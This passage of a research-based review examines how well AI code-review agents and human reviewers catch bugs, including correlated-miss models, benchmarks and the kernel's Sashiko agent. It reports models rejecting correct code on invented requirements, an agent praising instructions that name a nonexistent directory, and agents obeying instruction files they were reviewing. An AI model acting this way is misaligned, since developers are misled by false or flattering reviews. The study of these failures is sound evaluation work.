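Asking for an explanation and a fix made every model reject correct solutions more often. GPT-4o also accepted no faulty solutions, down from 2.4%, so the longer prompt made it stricter overall. The false rejections are a concern because review agents on live projects normally give a reason and propose a fix.

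When models rejected correct code, nearly half of their explanations were that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% were based on an invented requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Even when models correctly rejected faulty code, they often gave the wrong cause. GPT-4o described the symptom correctly in at least 94% of these cases, but identified the type of bug in only 58% to 71%, depending on the collection.

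To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen ran both the original code and the model's fix through tests. If the original passed and the fix behaved identically or broke something, they overruled the rejection. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while slightly more faulty code got through. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which are close to an answer key. Most real projects have less complete tests, and developers have often run them already before asking for a review.

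The problem is probably smaller for current agents than the study suggests. Most of its models are old, they could not run anything, and some of the written requirements allow more than one reading, so a few rejections may have been reasonable. Evidence from products in use is less extreme. In *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 150 comments by AI review tools on real pull requests and judged that 60.7% identified real issues. About two in five still did not, though the experts knew less about each project than its developers did.

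Even carefully made lists of known bugs leave many out. Zhang and colleagues report that each time someone rechecked the same 50 pull requests, they found real issues that earlier passes had missed. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), agents searched 20 whole repositories for bugs, and at most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Yet a panel of models, which had to try to demonstrate each bug, confirmed 85% of a sample of findings. The researchers graded some of these by hand and agreed with the panel 93% of the time, excluding cases that either side found inconclusive. The panel confirmed only 64% to 73% of the findings from three of the weaker models. Most of the unmatched findings were therefore real bugs, though many may have been bugs that the maintainers would never have bothered to fix.

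### Whether a second run agrees

Repeating a review with the same model can produce different findings, because models usually generate text with some randomness. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested five configurations of Claude on ten small JavaScript projects, running each review five times. They compared the results with those of a conventional analyser sold by their employer, Snyk.

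| Type of finding | Distinct findings | Appeared in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Also reported by Snyk's analyser | 158 | 134 (85%) |
| Reported only by the model | 161 | 22 (14%) |

Half of the model-only findings appeared in just one run, but the scoring widens the contrast with findings that matched the analyser's. A model matched the analyser if it reported the same type of vulnerability anywhere in the project, while a model-only finding had to recur at the same file and line to count as the same finding. If a model reported the same bug at a slightly different line in the next run, that report would count as a different finding.

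A model can report the same finding in every run and still be wrong. In one project, all 25 runs reported that a function was vulnerable to a database attack, though it only printed its input and never contacted a database. In another, all 25 reported a similar vulnerability that was probably real and that Snyk's analyser had missed. A model can also miss the same flaws in every run. In all five runs on the largest project, one version of Claude Opus 4.6 missed every flaw that let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. By contrast, the misses of the students searching for a letter T were almost entirely random.

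Larger searches vary more from run to run. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of a bug-finding agent on the image library Pillow, using the small model GPT-5 mini. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but together they produced 243 different ones. Of these, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, three runs found 76% of the total and five found 86%. Some of the extra findings may have been false alarms, so the number of real bugs may have grown more slowly.

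Verdicts can also change between runs. Across 44 pull requests in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, the decision whether to block the change differed between two runs in up to 25% of cases. In *VeeReview* (2026), Qwen3 32B, a small open model, scored 19 pull requests three times each and gave only five of them the same overall score every time.

Rerunning an agent will therefore catch some of the bugs it missed, but probably not all kinds. Paina and colleagues compared repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna with each other and with the maintainers' fixes. Even among bugs of the same type, the runs typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the fixes. The findings change from run to run, but the runs seem to miss many of the same bugs that maintainers care about.

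### Noticing what is missing

Some bugs are caused by missing code, such as an omitted check for negative numbers, so a reviewer has no faulty line to find. Paina and colleagues report that agents seem to find fewer bugs of this kind. For example, failures to handle a supported type of input made up 18% of the bugs that maintainers fixed but only 8% of those that agents found.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler version of the problem by giving 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking what was missing. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of missing items a model named with the share of its answers that were right. The best scores were 87.3% for poems and 96.0% for sequences of numbers, but only 40.0% for pull request diffs.

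Three of the models did far better at finding lines that the researchers had inserted, scoring at least 86.2% on the diffs. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model's attention connects each piece of text to other pieces that are present, and a gap provides nothing to connect to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports the explanation. But a placeholder also shows the model where to look, so it would probably help whatever the cause.

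In *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored about 99% on poems and 100% on numbers. On diffs, it scored 44.7% with a prompt that directed it to the changed lines and 23.4% with a more general one. Since the wording alone nearly doubled the score, the low results on diffs are partly due to unclear instructions about what to list.

AbsenceBench is also an imperfect model of code review, because the complete document is available for comparison and an ordinary program could find every difference. A reviewer looking for a missing check has to work out that it should exist. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer test, using medical notes. Models read the transcript of a consultation and scored two versions of the doctor's note, one containing an error. When the error was an addition or alteration, they gave the flawed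 note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models checking lists of acceptable answers caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries added to a list, but only 10% to 15% of the valid entries removed from it.

Recent models still often fail to notice that part of an object is missing from a picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, whether a particular part of an object was visible. When the part had been edited out, the models correctly answered no 40% to 70% of the time, compared with 98% for people. The cause could be either poor vision or difficulty noticing absence, so the result is only weak evidence about code review.

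Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. People may not have the same advantage in code review, since most of the developers who reviewed the holiday-booking code did not notice that it lacked a check for negative numbers.

Fox and colleagues did not find a usable way to detect omissions by rewording the question or having the models vote. Having the model list every fact in the transcript and then check the note for each one worked better. The best version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed nearly two thirds of the notes with omissions. A code reviewer could similarly list each input a function accepts and look for the check it needs, though the gain in medical notes may not carry over to code.

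## How much a second reviewer adds when misses are correlated

A second reviewer increases the number of defects found only by catching ones the first missed. Suppose an agent misses 30% of the defects in a set of changes and a person misses 40%. Together they could miss anywhere from none to 30% of the defects, depending on how much their misses overlap. Their separate miss rates are therefore not enough to predict how many defects they will miss as a pair.

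### The chance that both miss

Pick one defect at random. Let *a* be the chance that the first reviewer misses it and *b* the chance that the second does. Score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both miss, so the average product is the chance that both miss. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is P(both miss) − *ab*. Rearranging gives

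P(both miss) = *a* × *b* + covariance.

If the misses were independent, the covariance would be zero, and the agent and the person would both miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the defects. If they both miss 20%, the covariance is 0.08. Dividing the covariance by √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)) gives the correlation, which is about 0.36 here and is easier to compare between pairs of reviewers. The second reviewer adds less than they would with independent misses if the correlation is positive, and more if it is negative.

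### Where the covariance comes from

Two reviewers can have correlated misses even if they never communicate. The explanation comes from research on redundant software, in which several programs do the same job so that one can cover for another's failure. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) reasoned in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder to handle than others. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same reasoning to finding faults.

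Let *θ*(*i*) be the chance that a reviewer using a particular method misses defect *i*. If two such reviewers work separately, they both miss that defect with probability *θ*(*i*)². Averaged over all defects, this becomes

P(both miss) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The variance measures how much the defects differ in difficulty. It is positive unless every defect is equally hard to find, and when it is positive, two reviewers who use the same method will do worse as a pair than independence predicts. If the first reviewer misses a defect, it is probably one of the hard ones, and the second reviewer will probably miss it too.

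In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each has its own *θ*:

P(both miss) = average of *θ*<sub>A</sub> × average of *θ*<sub>B</sub> + covariance of *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>.

This covariance can be negative. Suppose that half the defects are swapped arguments and half are missing checks. Reviewers using method A miss 10% of the swaps and 70% of the missing checks, and reviewers using method B do the reverse. Every reviewer misses 40% overall, so if their misses were independent, any pair would miss 16% of the defects.

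| Pair | Swaps missed by both | Missing checks missed by both | All defects missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers using A | 10% × 10% = 1% | 70% × 70% = 49% | 25% |
| One using A, one using B | 10% × 70% = 7% | 70% × 10% = 7% | 7% |

The covariance is +0.09 for the first pair and −0.09 for the second.

Littlewood and colleagues also proved that combining two methods can help when the covariance is positive. If using method A twice would miss the same share of faults as using method B twice, then using each once misses a smaller share, unless every fault is exactly as hard to find with A as with B. When one method is much better, the combination is only guaranteed to miss no more than the geometric mean of those two shares. For example, if two runs of an agent would miss 16% of defects and two people would miss 36%, one of each would miss at most √(0.16 × 0.36) = 24%, which could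 be worse than running the agent twice. Whether to add a person or another run therefore depends on how good each reviewer is as well as how much they differ.

Eckhardt and Lee also derived a condition for several programs to be more reliable than one. The condition is needed because redundant programs often vote, and the majority may be wrong if most of them fail on the same input. Code reviewers don't have to vote, so a second review can add false alarms but cannot cause more misses, as long as the second reviewer doesn't change how the first one works.

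### Programs that failed together

The difficulty model contradicted a common assumption about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the output is chosen by vote. Advocates expected the programs to fail independently, which would make them extremely reliable as a group. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method has revived because language models have made additional versions cheap to produce.

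The best-known test of the independence assumption dates from 1986. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately from the same carefully checked specification. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

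The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. If the failures had been independent, we would have expected only about 126 inputs with more than one failure, given the programs' individual failure rates.

Some of these failures came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Students from both universities made the shared mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain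 them.

Supporters of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had written small programs without a strict development method or enough testing. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. The critics had also counted identical faults, but different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

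The objection that the programs were small is harder to dismiss. The programs averaged about 550 lines, and Knight and Leveson had limited their original conclusion to the one problem they tested. They replied that their critics' programs were small too, which is true but doesn't show that the result holds for large systems.

Redundancy helped even though failures were correlated. According to figures in the reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority in a group of three failed on about 40, which made failures about 17 times rarer. An engineer who assumed that programs with that average failure rate failed independently would have expected a majority to fail on only one or two inputs per million, an improvement of several hundred times.

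Knight and Leveson also mention an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind coincident failures. They suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. Code reviewers could have this problem too. A reviewer who also forgets the 180-degree case won't notice that the code omits it, even when reading carefully.

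Evidence from industry doesn't show how much it helps to have separate teams develop different versions of the same software. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found no reports of catastrophic failures caused by software design faults in safety-critical systems that used this approach. But there was too little data to tell whether the same effort would have achieved more if used another way. Boeing decided against separate software versions for its 777 airliner because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

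### Checking code and testing it

The railway-signalling experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed is closer to code review, because its participants looked for faults instead of creating them. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. Each student then worked on two simulated signalling programs, each with eight seeded faults. Both methods could in principle find every fault. After exclusions, the results covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

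Checkers missed 42.6% of the faults on average and testers missed 48.3%. Littlewood and colleagues used the miss rates for each fault to calculate what would remain after two rounds of work.

| Two rounds of work | Faults expected to remain | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Checking twice | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Testing twice | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| Checking once and testing once | 18.9% | 20.6% |

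Testing was the weaker method, but it was still a better second step after checking than another check. The two methods had trouble with different faults. Four faults involved the rule that turns a train's route into a label in the code, and checkers missed these 70% of the time, compared with 29% for testers. For the other twelve faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. The covariance between the two methods' miss rates was therefore slightly negative, at −0.017.

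The negative sign is weak evidence, however. It corresponds to a correlation of about −0.25 between the two sets of miss rates, which chance could easily produce with only 16 faults. It also came entirely from one program, where the covariance was −0.038. In the other program, the covariance was +0.004. But the advantage of mixing the methods did not depend on a negative covariance, because even in the second program, checking and testing left 19.9% of the faults undetected, compared with 23.5% for checking twice.

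Nobody in the experiment both checked and tested the same program, so the figures for pairs combine separate groups' results and assume that the second person doesn't know what the first one found. The participants were students, and professional signalling engineers might differ more or less in what they miss.

Littlewood and colleagues add that removing the most faults is not always the best way to make software reliable. The same formulas apply if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail, but the weighting can change the size or even the sign of the covariance. The effect can be large. In IBM data that the 2001 review cites, a third of the faults would each have caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. For dangerous software, it would make sense to weight faults by their potential harm too, since even a rare failure may kill someone.

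### A person and an agent on the same bugs

CRBugBench lets us apply the formula to people and a review agent. Human reviewers caught half of its 1,000 open-source bugs before the merge. Yang and colleagues checked whether each bug appeared in the Claude Opus 5 agent's top five findings.

| | Agent caught it | Agent missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers caught it | 398 | 102 | 500 |
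| Human reviewers missed it | 321 | 179 | 500 |
| Total | 719 | 281 | 1,000 |

Together, people and the agent caught 821 of the bugs, or 82.1%, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone. Both missed the remaining 17.9%. People missed 50% and the agent missed 28.1%, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed 0.5 × 0.281 = 14.05%. The difference is a covariance of 0.0385, which gives a correlation of about 0.17, so people and the agent had only a weak tendency to miss the same bugs. Adding the human catches cut the agent's misses by 36%, from 281 to 179, compared with the 50% expected if misses were independent.

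The 50% catch rate for people comes from the benchmark's design, because Yang and colleagues selected 500 bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 that reviewers had missed. They report finding the two kinds in similar proportions while building the benchmark, at 49.7% and 50.3%. But they searched for each kind separately and with different filters, so these shares are a poor estimate of how many bugs reviewers catch.

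The result depends a good deal on the human catch rate. Suppose the agent still finds 79.6% of the bugs people catch and 64.2% of those they miss, but people catch a different share.

| Share people catch | Agent alone | Agent and people | Added by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 73% | 5 points |
| 50% | 72% | 82% | 10 points |
| 75% | 76% | 91% | 15 points |

A project's gain from hurried reviewers might therefore be half the headline figure. The correlation changes much less, staying between 0.14 and 0.17.

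The table leaves out bugs that nobody ever found. Suppose there were 200, all of which human reviewers missed by definition. If the agent missed them too, the share of bugs caught by people or the agent would fall to 68% and the correlation would double to 0.34. If the agent would have caught all 200, the combined share would rise to 85% and the correlation would fall to 0.06. The true values are probably in between, since agents report real bugs that maintainers never recorded.

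Faulty tasks could also distort the correlation. The hand check of 40 tasks implies that about 75 of the 1,000 contain no real bug that a reviewer could find. If all 75 were among the 500 bugs found after merging, the agent would have caught 321 of the 425 real ones, or 76%. That is close to its 80% on the other half, so most of the correlation would disappear. This is an extreme case, but the bugs found after merging may well include more faulty tasks, because tracing a later fix back to the change that caused a bug is error-prone.

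Finally, the 82.1% figure depends on the assumptions that developers act on every correct finding and that human reviewers catch the same bugs with or without the agent. The second assumption is doubtful if the reviewers read the agent's comments first.

### A second model in place of the person

Running a second model is cheaper than asking a colleague, but evidence from outside code review suggests that even models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

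On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would agree 13% of the time. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

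Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would presumably agree more often than chance too. More importantly, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while the joint-miss formula depends on how often both are wrong. Two models could rarely both be wrong and still give the same answer whenever they were.

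Agreement on wrong answers matters more for false alarms and mistaken diagnoses. If two models report the same nonexistent fault, a developer may take the second report as confirmation. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used one model's answers to grade another's. The grader marked shared mistakes as correct, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself. A model that checks another model's findings could accept shared mistakes in the same way.

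Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even closer resemblance in forecasting. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the chances of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the measure subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast, which creates correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any knowledge or bias. The figure is therefore little help in predicting whether models will miss the same bugs.

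An experiment with code gives more direct evidence. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

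| Writer | Without review | Reviewed by the same model | Reviewed by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Most of the gain on GPT-5.5's drafts came from having a second pass at all. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failing programs and broke six working ones, while Claude repaired 26 and broke five. Claude's review therefore left six more correct programs, but this may reflect its greater ability at these problems rather than a tendency to miss different errors, since Claude also wrote much better drafts. At least one of the repairs only removed formatting marks that had stopped the tests from reading the program.

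Claude's drafts are a better test of whether a different model finds different faults. Ten of them failed. GPT-5.5 repaired three of these, and Claude repaired three when it reviewed its own work. But GPT-5.5 made the results worse overall because it also broke 13 working programs, while Claude broke three. Ten failures are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two reviewers may have repaired different ones.

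The breakages also depend on the setup, in which the reviewer's version automatically replaced the draft. Reviewers normally write comments, and an author can reject a bad suggestion. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the program needs changing. Their experiment also cannot distinguish faults the reviewer overlooked from faults it noticed but failed to repair.

### Pooling several models' findings

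CRBugBench tested pooled reviews on real changes. Yang and colleagues started with GPT-5.6 Sol, then collected three or five separate reviews and had another agent merge them into one list. The reviews all came from GPT-5.6 Sol in one version, and from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in another. The table shows how often the bug was among the top five findings.

| Review | Found before merging | Found after merging | Average cost |
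|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol once | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol three times | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol five times | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| Three different models | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |

Three different models added 1.2 and 3.8 percentage points, slightly less than three runs of the same model. This need not contradict the difficulty models, which favour variety, because they concern bugs that at least one reviewer finds, while the table shows only bugs that survived the merging. On its own, Claude Opus 4.8 had caught 70.0% of the bugs found before merging, more than the pooled review that included it. Unless it did much worse in the pooled runs, the merging agent must have dropped some correct findings.

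The length of the lists supports this explanation but does not prove it. For bugs found before merging, the list from three different models contained 2.9 findings on average, barely more than the 2.7 from GPT-5.6 Sol alone, so the limit of five findings rarely mattered. Either the three reviews overlapped heavily or the merging agent discarded many of the findings that appeared in only one. A team that pools reviews to cover more defects should probably keep findings that only one reviewer makes and accept the extra false alarms.

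Another result suggests that the overlap is large, at least for the strongest model. Yang and colleagues report that replacing another model with Claude Opus 5 caused regressions of at most 1.2%. If that figure is the share of all bugs that the other model caught and Claude Opus 5 missed, then adding any one of those models to Claude Opus 5 would raise the share caught by at most 1.2 percentage points.

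### Why the two gains are not comparable

The benchmark cannot support a comparison between these small gains and the 10.2 points that people added to Claude Opus 5, so it does not show that a person adds as much as several models. The first 500 bugs were included only because human reviewers caught them, so people get credit for all 500 by definition. No model has a set of bugs selected in this way. If researchers had instead built half the benchmark from bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol reported in the original reviews, GPT-5.6 Sol would have looked like the best reviewer to add.

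The calculations differ as well. The human gain counts every bug that a reviewer caught, with no limit on comments and no deduction for mistaken ones. The pooled models' gain counts only findings that another agent kept and ranked in the top five. The starting points are also far apart, at 71.9% for Claude Opus 5 and an average of 57.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. "People" here means everyone who reviewed the change, possibly several developers who knew the project well, while each model reviewed it once.

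A fair comparison would use defects that neither people nor models helped select, such as seeded ones. Researchers would give the same code changes to new human reviewers and several models, keep every finding, and count false alarms for both. They could then calculate how much one more person and one more model would each add to the same first review at the same cost.

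## What people and models each find that the other missed

Open-source projects' public review records contain many defects that people caught and models missed, or the reverse. The records are much less useful for determining whether people or models catch more, because most collections of defects start from what one side found or missed.

### Sashiko, a review agent for the Linux kernel

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, send proposed changes (patches) to public mailing lists, where others comment on them. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (March 2026) announced an agent that reviews every patch sent to the main list and several others. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Gushchin works at Google, which provides the computing power, and the Linux Foundation owns the project.

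The agent's documentation, Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, describes eleven stages. In each of the first seven, the model examines the patch with a different concern:

1. the purpose of the change and its overall design
2. whether the code does what the author's message claims
3. the order in which the code runs, including errors it fails to handle
4. memory and other resources
5. coordination between pieces of code that run at the same time
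6. security
7. correct use of hardware

The eighth stage merges duplicate concerns. The ninth compares the remaining concerns with those the model dismissed earlier and keeps only the ones the code supports. The tenth checks them again and estimates their severity, and the last writes an email to the mailing list.

Seven narrow instructions should cover more dangers than a single one, and the second stage is meant to counter misplaced trust in the author's description, as in the Selenium case. Gushchin reports that recall rose from the low 30s to the low 50s percent in a couple of months, and credits better models, stages and prompts. It is unclear how much each contributed.

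To measure recall, Gushchin used 1,000 recent bug fixes. Kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" line to a repair, naming the earlier change that caused the bug. All of the bugs had passed human review, and Sashiko found 53.6% of them. The "Fixes:" line comes from someone who has just worked out what went wrong, so it probably identifies the cause more reliably than tracing altered lines back through a project's history. Gushchin did not filter the bugs, and some, such as obscure build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to see by reading the code, so even an excellent reviewer would score below 100%.

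The false-alarm rate is much less certain. According to the documentation, it is "well within 20% range" based on limited manual checks, and most of the false alarms are debatable. Gushchin writes that Sashiko is rarely completely wrong but sometimes raises trivial points. The announcement includes a request for a collection of patches known to be free of faults, which would make false alarms easier to measure.

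### What kernel developers have reported

Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of reviewing it. A blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), recounts the dispute that followed. Morton said that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews found real bugs. Another developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, objected that this figure counts whole reviews, so the false-alarm rate for individual comments is worse.

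The difference can be large. Suppose Sashiko writes ten reviews with three comments each, and six of the reviews contain a real bug. Then 12 of the 30 comments (40%) are false alarms if every comment in those six reviews is right, and 24 (80%) are false alarms if only one comment in each of the six is right. Both figures are well above the documentation's 20%, although they would be lower if some of the comments made useful points about something other than a bug.

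Developers' experiences differ just as widely. In the mailing-list thread *Stop false review statements*, one developer complains of "useless noise" and misleading comments. Another replies that Sashiko has found many real bugs in patches people had already marked as reviewed. This developer says that after several weeks they trust its feedback significantly more than human reviews.

Some of the disagreement may come from who has to deal with the comments. In *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the news site LWN, pbonzini (2026) reports that most developers they had talked to found the false-alarm rate acceptable. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in pbonzini's recent patches, including a few small bugs. Still, pbonzini thought the reports were useful to authors of complex changes but not yet ready for maintainers. An author knows the code and can often dismiss a mistaken comment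 quickly, while a maintainer may first have to work out what the code does. Maintainers' time for review is scarce. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) argues that review has always limited how fast large open-source projects can develop.

The kernel's leadership supports Sashiko. When a dispute over the tool broke out in July 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called AI "clearly a useful" tool, according to Ferreira (2026), in *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that kernel developers now run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. This should remove many mistakes that only one model makes, but it could also discard real bugs that only one model notices, as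 with CRBugBench's pooled reviews.

### AI audits of established software

An audit of existing code looks for bugs that remain after years of human review. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. If there were at least 2,000 raw findings, fewer than 5% became reports. Some of the rest may have been real, because sorting also removes duplicates and trivial problems. The pilot suggests that the number of raw findings is a poor guide to how many worthwhile bugs a model has found.

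The kernel's security record offers similar evidence. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman published a graph showing a steep rise in CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. AI tools finding old flaws could explain the rise, but so could more people looking for flaws, or a change in which flaws the kernel's developers choose to catalogue. The graph therefore cannot show how many of these flaws human reviewers would have kept missing.

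### People's comments on agent instruction files

The widest gap in the other direction is in files that are not code. Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, list the commands coding agents should run, the conventions they should follow and the files they should leave alone. No compiler or test can check whether these instructions are sensible, and a careless line can do harm. On one project, a reviewer pointed out that the new permissions let an agent display any file, so the agent might read a file of passwords and send them to the model.

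*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files. In over 70% of them, nobody made a substantive comment on the instructions. People and AI reviewers both commented on the instructions in 446 of the pull requests, 139 of which contained an instruction file written by AI. In 109 of those 139 (78%), a person raised at least one substantive concern that the AI reviewer had missed.

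A reviewer can easily miss at least one concern when a pull request raises several. The researchers later tested agents on human concerns that averaged about four per pull request. A reviewer with an 80% chance of catching each of four concerns would still miss at least one in 59% of pull requests (1 − 0.8⁴). A fair comparison would also need the share of pull requests in which the AI reviewer raised a valid concern that people had missed.

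AI reviewers on live projects may not have been set up to examine instructions, so Yang, He and Zhou also ran a direct test. They gave each change to three agents, along with the full repository as it stood at the time. Two people then judged how many of the 1,912 concerns human reviewers had raised also appeared in each agent's review.

| Agent | Model | Human concerns recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 (3.9%) |
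| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |
| At least one of the three | | 132 (6.9%) |

All three agents missed the same 93% of concerns, so the paper's description of them as missing largely different concerns is misleading. They also tended to catch the same ones. Across the three pairs of agents, both agents in a pair caught the same concern 33 times, compared with about four times if their catches had been independent. Adding more agents of this kind would therefore help less than their separate scores suggest.

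The agents did worst on questions of judgement. People objected 146 times that an instruction was too obvious or empty to be useful, and the agents together raised one of these objections. They raised none of the 38 concerns people had about files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project. In one case, the instructions mentioned a nonexistent directory, and OpenCode praised the file for describing the folder structure correctly.

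This is partly because the agents reviewed these files superficially. About a third of Codex's reviews were shorter than 600 characters and did not discuss the instructions. Agents also load instruction files automatically when they start work in a repository, so an agent may follow the rules it is supposed to assess. Yang, He and Zhou report several such cases.

The scoring is also harsh, because an agent got no credit for a valid concern that people had not raised. About a third of the human concerns were that something was missing, and a set of instructions can have many useful additions. A second person might also have suggested different ones, but the study did not make that comparison. Two agents also said that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, which the paper calls an invention. Java 25 did become a long-term-support version in September 2025, so the agents may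 have applied a newer fact to an older change.

Still, the gap is too wide for strict scoring to explain all of it, and the missed concerns were worth raising. Where the outcome is known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed, though the researchers had used such action as one sign that a concern was valid. The study is good evidence that these agents could not replace human reviewers of instruction files, but it provides little evidence about ordinary code, which Yang, He and Zhou say the same agents review competently.

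### Human comments that ChatGPT repeated

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) made a similar comparison for code, using a much older model, in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. They read 739 comments by human reviewers on 40 Java and Python projects and kept the 447 that asked for an improvement. They then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4 Turbo, review the same files.

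ChatGPT made the same recommendation as the person in 45 cases (10%). In another 58, it identified the same kind of problem in the same place but was vague or proposed a different fix, which brings the total to 103 (23%). Some of the points it missed required no knowledge of the rest of the project. For example, when a setting's type was changed from a time to a duration, a reviewer asked the author to rename the setting to match, but ChatGPT made no comments on that change. It also missed every faulty "if" condition that people had found.

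But ChatGPT made 1,189 comments that did not match any human one, even partly. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of 292.

| Judgement | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 39% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 23% |
| Too generic to act on | 86 | 29% |
| Could not judge | 23 | 8% |

One of the meaningful comments identified a bug that human reviewers had overlooked. The code was supposed to shorten two lists of website domains, one of successful renewals and one of failures, if either was too long. When the list of failures was too long, the code saved the shortened version over the list of successes, so the list of failures stayed too long and the list of successes was lost. The faulty line closely resembles the correct one a few lines above it, which may be why people missed it.

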